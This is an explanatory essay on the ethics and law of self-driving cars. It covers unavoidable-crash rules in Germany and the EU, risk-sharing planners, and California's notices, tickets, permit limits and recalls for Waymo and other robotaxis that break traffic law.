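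In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that the company's future self-driving cars would prioritise saving the people inside. According to *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019), the company later retracted the policy, explaining that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another.

J. Christian Gerdes earlier proposed expressing some duties as constraints and others as costs. He and his colleagues have since argued that traffic law and the duty of care already settle most of these dilemmas. If another road user breaks a duty and puts the car in danger, the car may break a traffic rule to escape, but it must not breach its duty of care to anyone else. For example, when an oncoming driver swerves into its lane, the car may cross onto an empty verge, but it must not swerve into a cyclist. If no safe path remains, it brakes and hits the car that caused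 the danger.

This approach agrees with the criminal lawyers' answer and is much easier to program than a comparison of lives. It also draws attention to the seconds before the emergency, when passing the van at 34 km/h instead of 50 may avoid the dilemma. But it depends on finding someone who has broken a duty, so it gives less guidance when a tyre bursts through no one's fault or a four-year-old runs into the road.

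### Rules from Germany and the EU

Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, argues that legislatures should regulate how a car responds in an unavoidable crash, because somebody decides that response in advance. A legislature can balance the interests of different road users, publish the result and answer to voters for it.

One objection is that any crash rule violates human dignity by turning people into items in a calculation. Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that states already distribute risks of death in advance. Compulsory vaccination very occasionally kills somebody, waiting lists for organs determine who receives a transplant, and the United States used a lottery to draft soldiers for Vietnam. She thinks such schemes are compatible with dignity if they distribute the risks fairly. A crash rule that favoured people by race, sex, age or usefulness would be unfair, and she thinks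 states have a duty to prohibit it.

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in June 2017. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan draw attention to the opening rules, which make safety for all road users the main purpose of automated driving systems. For unavoidable accidents, the commission ranked human life above animals and property. It prohibited distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and offsetting victims against one another. It also held that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who don't. It considered a real choice between one life and another too dependent on circumstances for a standard rule.

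The same rules allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish designing a car from selecting a victim. A designer may choose a braking strategy that injures fewer people overall, because it improves everyone's chances, but the car may not steer towards a person who was safe in order to spare a larger group. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* formalises a "German rule" that does not make this distinction. The rule counts how many people each action is certain to kill beyond the unavoidable minimum, and requires an action for which that number is zero. If staying on course kills five and swerving kills one, the numbers are 4 and 0, so the car must swerve. The commission's ban appears to rule out that calculation.

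In 2021 the German legislature adopted part of the commission's work. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of the interests at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it may not give some lives more weight than others because of personal characteristics. The section omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another and its protection for people who are not involved. A car programmed to always kill the smaller group would arguably comply with the statute but break the commission's rule, though general criminal law might still forbid it.

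Even the agreed parts are hard to apply. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50% chance of brain damage is worse than a 10% chance of death, which ranking life above health doesn't settle. She also cites research on collisions between two cars in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Software that could estimate age and minimised expected deaths would therefore tend to steer towards the young. It would be using age to predict injury rather than to value lives, but that distinction would probably not matter to the person it hit.

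In 2020, the European Commission's expert group on driverless mobility published 20 non-binding recommendations. The group thought that a car's behaviour in an emergency could be ethical if it resulted from the way the car distributes risk throughout ordinary driving, and it did not prescribe what a car should do in each kind of crash. It also recommended that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the other way round.

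### How far from the cyclist, and how far from the oncoming car?

Car design has always shifted risk between people. A bull bar, the rigid metal frame on the front of some off-road vehicles, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. A self-driving car's planning software also shifts risk whenever it chooses where to drive within a lane, although no single choice looks like a moral decision.

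Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger passes the cyclist on a wide stretch of the street while another car approaches. It can leave her a gap of 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1 metres, all of which meet the German minimum of 1.5 metres in towns. A wider gap brings the taxi closer to the oncoming car. The invented figures below give the expected number of serious injuries to each person per 100 million such passes.

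| Gap to the cyclist | Cyclist | Taxi passenger | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| 1.8 metres | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 2.1 metres | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses 1.8 metres. One that gives priority to whoever is worst off chooses 2.1 metres, because this reduces the highest risk anyone bears from 8 to 6. A planner that shares risk as equally as possible also chooses 2.1 metres.

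If the taxi carries four passengers, each with the same risk as before, the totals become 17, 18 and 31, and the planner that minimises total risk moves closer to the cyclist. She could reasonably object, because the passengers chose the ride and benefit from it, while she gains nothing from sharing the road with a full taxi.

In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published a planner that makes such trade-offs explicit. For each path, it estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. It then weighs four principles as costs: reducing total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, and considering who is responsible for a risk. A fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, works much like a hard constraint.

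Geisslinger and his colleagues tested these principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and released their code. They designed the planner to follow the EU expert group's recommendations, and it applies to everyday driving as well as emergencies. Such simulations can show how changing the weights moves risk from one group to another, which a regulator would want to know before approving a car. They cannot determine the right weights, and their results are only as accurate as the estimates of probability and harm.

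The principles also conflict with one another. The equality principle alone would favour a path that put the passenger in more danger without making the cyclist any safer, because their risks would then be closer. The responsibility principle can be harsh if the planner gives less weight to the risk to anyone who breaks a rule, including a child who runs across the road.

The planner also has to consider more than risk, since the taxi could avoid nearly all the risks in the table by staying behind the cyclist. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) collects experts' expectations of automated vehicles in situations like this. These expectations include equal treatment and protection for vulnerable road users, but also avoiding excessive caution that disrupts traffic. Some experts placed the duty of safety on the designers.

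A more accurate planner may distribute risk less fairly. If the car's cameras detect a cyclist's helmet, the planner can predict a less serious head injury and leave her less room than it would leave a cyclist without one. She would then bear extra risk because she had taken a precaution. To prevent this, the designer could program the planner to treat every cyclist as bareheaded, even when the cameras detect a helmet.

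## What happens when a driverless car breaks the law?

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped the car and found nobody in the driver's seat. "Since there was no human driver, a ticket couldn't be issued," the police department said in a statement that Jacobs quotes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. Instead, the department told Waymo about the turn so the company could correct its software.

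Waymo already received parking tickets, because those are issued against the vehicle and its registered owner has to pay. But Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* that citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. With no licence holder in the car, a robotaxi could run a red light in California without anyone getting a ticket.

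### A notice instead of a ticket

The legislature responded with Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in 2024. It created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026. *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines the notice as alleging a violation "by an autonomous vehicle while the autonomous technology is engaged". On this wording, the car commits the violation, but the manufacturer has to deal with the consequences. Groveman's reason is that the manufacturer is the one that can correct the car's behaviour.

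Suppose an officer in San Francisco sees a driverless car fail to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the officer writes a notice giving the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate, and confirming that the automated system was engaged. If the officer has stopped the car, they leave the notice where the registration papers are kept or give it to a company employee who comes to the scene. Otherwise, they send it to the manufacturer and the DMV within 72 hours.

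The manufacturer must forward the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer reasonably believed the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review. The department can then demand sensor data, video, and the software's steering and braking commands. The duty to report is a contrary-to-duty obligation, discussed earlier, because it arises only when the company's car has allegedly broken another rule. The notice also comes close to being a record of a breach, which a planner's penalty score cannot provide.

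The section that creates these notices sets no fine, although newspapers have generally called them tickets. Under the statute, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute the notice. Notices resemble penalty points on a driving licence more than fines. One changes little, but the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit if violations continue or the company can't correct them. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who co-wrote the computer-driver proposal, said in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but a record of violations lets the department act on patterns.

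The record will have gaps because an officer has to observe the violation. If the only witness is a passer-by who films the car cutting off the pedestrian, no officer can issue a notice based on the video. The department can still require the company to explain the incident, since its rules let it ask for information after any credible report, including one from the public. It is not clear how many notices police have issued since July, or whether any has led to a limit on a permit. State Senator Dave Cortese predicted that the rules might not change companies' operations dramatically in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

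### Duties towards emergency services

The new rules also deal with cars that get in the way of firefighters, police and ambulances. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions with failed traffic lights while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. Officials in Austin reported that a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting.

A human driver can respond to a shout or a wave. As a substitute, California requires the company's staff to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to know what the car is doing. Someone standing beside the car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

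Officials can send a "geofencing" message, which marks out an area that the fleet must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its cars. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to clear the area, although several press reports state that they must do so within two minutes. A robotaxi stuck between two fire engines could still be there ten minutes later without the company having missed the deadline.

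A further measure followed in October. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that the state would penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Shorter obstructions may do just as much harm, since someone in cardiac arrest may have only minutes. The penalty therefore seems suited to companies that abandon a stranded car, while the permit rules have to deal with shorter obstructions.

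Cortese has proposed a stricter law, Senate Bill 1246, which would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. According to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the bill would also set requirements for emergency response and for technicians who attend incidents locally. The state Senate passed it 27 to 9 before the committee considered it on 1 July.

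### The same violation in Arizona and Texas

Other states had already allowed police to issue a citation when a driverless car breaks the law. Jacobs names Arizona as one of them, and there the citation goes to the company behind the car. But officers don't always use this power. In June 2024 a Phoenix police officer stopped a Waymo that had driven in a lane for oncoming traffic, but did not issue a citation.

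In Texas, the San Bruno U-turn would have led to an ordinary citation, issued to the car's owner or the authorised company. But Texas can suspend an authorisation only over actual or likely serious injury. California's rules on notices now impose no fine for the same U-turn. However, the department can more easily stop a pattern of breaches, because it can limit a permit without waiting for serious injuries.

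The two states also differ over privately owned cars. Texas tickets the owner, while in California the notice concerns the manufacturer even if someone else owns the car. California's approach seems better for driving errors, but less so if the car erred because its owner left a sensor covered in mud.

### Do fines change behaviour?

San Francisco's parking tickets are the best available test of whether fines work, since the city has ticketed Waymo for years. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) cites city data, obtained by the news site Gazetteer SF, that show a steep rise in these tickets.

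| Period | Parking tickets to Waymo | Tickets per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 146 |

The 8,309 tickets since January 2025 cost Waymo $957,008, or about $115 each. At the 2026 rate, the company pays roughly $17,000 a week. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 1,200 cars, so the tickets cost about $2 per car per day, which a company can easily treat as a business expense.

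The rise doesn't prove that the cars park worse than they used to. Waymo has added cars and passengers, and more traffic wardens may be looking out for them. Waymo's average fleet in the city would have had to grow sevenfold between 2024 and 2025 for the number of tickets per car to stay the same. The city's figures don't include the total number of stops, so they don't show whether the proportion of illegal stops rose or fell.

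Waymo's cars got about 15% of their tickets in three places: 577 at 85 North Point Street, near a tourist pier, 369 two blocks away, and 288 on a short stretch of Drumm Street in the financial district. A human driver who got five tickets at one address would probably stop parking there, and Waymo could move its pick-up point for the whole fleet by editing a map. Either it considered the location worth the fines, or the people who paid them had little influence on where the cars stopped. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it pays through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its parking.

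Herger, who writes sympathetically about robotaxis, blames the tickets on a shortage of kerb space. A taxi in San Francisco has to stop within 12 inches (30 cm) of the kerb, away from bus stops, hydrants, driveways and cycle lanes, and he thinks this is often nearly impossible without dropping passengers too far from their destinations. That may explain many of the tickets. But the most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles such as tour buses, and the car's planning software could treat those spaces as closed. The shortage also means that Waymo benefits from each illegal stop, so if the city wants to end them, it has a reason to raise the fine.

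Austin's total is far smaller. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports 83 parking citations since 2024, totalling $9,325, most of them for tow-away zones. The two cities differ in fleet size, kerb rules and enforcement, so the gap doesn't show that Waymo's cars park better in Austin.

### Taking away the freeway

California's rules let the Department of Motor Vehicles limit a company's permit by reducing its fleet, hours or area, closing a type of road to it, or requiring a person in the vehicle. The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act at once if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company may then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

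The department used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026. Waymo had started carrying passengers on California freeways a year earlier. After several cars entered construction zones in the spring, it paused freeway rides in May, recalled its fleet in June, and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, one tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates and quotes the department's finding of "recurring incursions" into places where people were working.

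Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the department imposed the ban anyway. Keeping out of a closed road is a public-law duty, and a car breaches it whether or not it hits a worker. The ban is fairly narrow, since Waymo's cars may still use ordinary streets, where the department had not found the same hazard. By contrast, when the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, it took all of that company's driverless cars off the road.

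Waymo can return to California's freeways only by demonstrating "effective corrective actions" to the department, whereas a company that is fined can pay and carry on as before. The ban also led Waymo to stop freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its cars' performance. It prevents driverless violations on California freeways even before anyone has found the software error. But it also prevents trips the cars would have driven lawfully, and some of those passengers will presumably travel with human drivers, who also make mistakes.

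### The school buses and the recall

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. Under Texas law, drivers approaching from either direction must stop before they reach the bus, and may not go on until it moves off, its driver waves them past or the signals stop. Drivers on the far side of a divided highway are exempt. Leaving out the exemption and the driver's wave, an engineer could write the rule in the same form as the one for pedestrian crossings:

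G(signals on → (¬pass W signals off))

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front while children were getting off. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and its car could not see the lights or the stop sign from where it was. As with "clear" at the pedestrian crossing, the formula would stop such a car only if "signals off" meant that the cameras can see the lights and the lights are off.

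NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In November, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined. Atlanta's schools also reported several incidents.

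In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In a recall, a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and has to remedy it. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which reaches the whole fleet without garage visits, whereas no authority could correct 3,000 human drivers this way. A recall therefore addresses the cause of the violations in a way that a fine or a permit limit does not.

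The Austin district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, opened its own investigation. Freeway violations also continued after a recall. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* attributes the June recall to 13 incidents in closed construction zones and counts it as the fleet's sixth, but cars entered another closure in November.

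It is hard to show that an update has worked, because any one car rarely meets the situation and the error may be rare too. Suppose a fleet meets 300 school buses with their lights flashing and stops for all of them. Even if the cars failed once in every 100 encounters on average, they would have about a 5% chance of doing this. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a regulator would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. On real streets, children would be getting off the bus during many of those tests, which is a strong argument for using simulations and closed tracks.

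The measures also work together. California may immediately suspend cars under an open federal recall of their driving system until the company complies. The department doesn't have to prove the defect again, and the company has a reason to finish the repair quickly.

| Measure | What it acts on | What ends it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or ticket | The company's money | Payment | Can be cheaper than changing the behaviour |
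| California notice | The company's record with the regulator | The department's review | Depends on an officer seeing the violation |
| Permit limit | Where, when and how many cars drive | Evidence that the company has corrected the problem | Stops lawful driving too |
| Recall | The software of every affected car | A remedy for the defect | The remedy may not work |

### When a human is supervising

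If a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's most advanced driver-assistance software, had made the U-turn in San Bruno, the officers could have ticketed the person in the driver's seat under existing law. The software is a Level 2 system, so that person is still the driver.

NHTSA nevertheless opened a preliminary evaluation of the software in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, mostly cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December, the agency had identified about 80 violations. A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The agency can then close the investigation or upgrade it to a more detailed engineering analysis before seeking a recall.

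The agency investigates whether the software has a safety defect, not whether drivers broke traffic law, so it may still find a defect even if every driver involved was at fault. Whether the software is defective depends partly on whether a supervisor has a fair chance to intervene. When a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h, a system that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², starts braking about 32 metres before the line. A human who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², must start reacting about 35 metres before it. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore reacts too late to stop at the line. To be safe, the supervisor would have to brake at every red light before there was any sign of an error, and so would hardly use the system.

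Running a red light can breach both the driver's duty to the state and the manufacturer's duty not to sell a defective system. Fining the driver penalises one person but leaves the error in other cars with the same system. Removing the human driver makes it simpler to assign blame, but it also removes someone who might have caught the mistake. Tesla has begun to remove the driver with its Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an investigation into the vehicle one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

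### Counts without rates

These records show that driverless cars break traffic rules, sometimes repeatedly and after their makers thought they had fixed the problem. The more serious cases, except for the San Bruno U-turn at a permanent traffic light, involved temporary rules. School-bus signals, road closures and police traffic breaks apply for minutes or hours, often at places where the map shows nothing unusual. A planner can look up a speed limit or a solid line, but it has to recognise a temporary rule from lights, cones and the behaviour of officials.

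The records don't show whether driverless cars break the law more often than people do. Even comparing companies by their number of crashes can mislead, because some drive much more than others. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 (94%) crashes of autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, up to 19 November. But Waymo also does most of the driving. An analysis by the California Assembly put its mileage in the state since 2023 at 61.5 million miles, while all the companies with test permits together drove about 9 million test miles in a year. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

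Crash counts are also a poor measure of how often cars break the law. The cars on Route 101 broke the rules without hitting anyone, and a car that obeys every rule can still be hit from behind at a red light. Waymo's good safety record therefore doesn't show that its cars obey the law, and their violations don't disprove that record.

California's new rules require companies with deployment permits to report every quarter how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode, so the department can now calculate each company's rate of notices per mile. But notices cover only what an officer saw and decided to write down. If officers watch robotaxis more closely than other cars, or find the form too much trouble, the rate will change even if the driving doesn't.

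The human side of the comparison is even less certain. In the German motorway recordings described earlier, nearly two thirds of vehicles broke at least one formalised rule within a few seconds, and police would have ticketed hardly any of those drivers. A company's logs, by contrast, could record every moment its cars spent above the speed limit. Comparing those logs with tickets given to human drivers would make the machines look far worse than they are. Comparing the tickets with notices sent to companies would be fairer, but only if police were equally likely to catch and record violations by human drivers and driverless cars.

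A fair comparison of human drivers and robotaxis needs the same observer, the same definition of a violation and the same kind of situation. School buses come close to meeting these conditions because many carry cameras that film every vehicle that passes while the lights are flashing. If a district also counted the vehicles that stopped, it could calculate violations per encounter for human drivers and for each robotaxi company. Suppose 100 of 10,000 human drivers passed a stopped bus, and 10 of 500 robotaxis did. The humans would have committed ten times as many violations, but the robotaxis would have been twice as likely to commit one per encounter.
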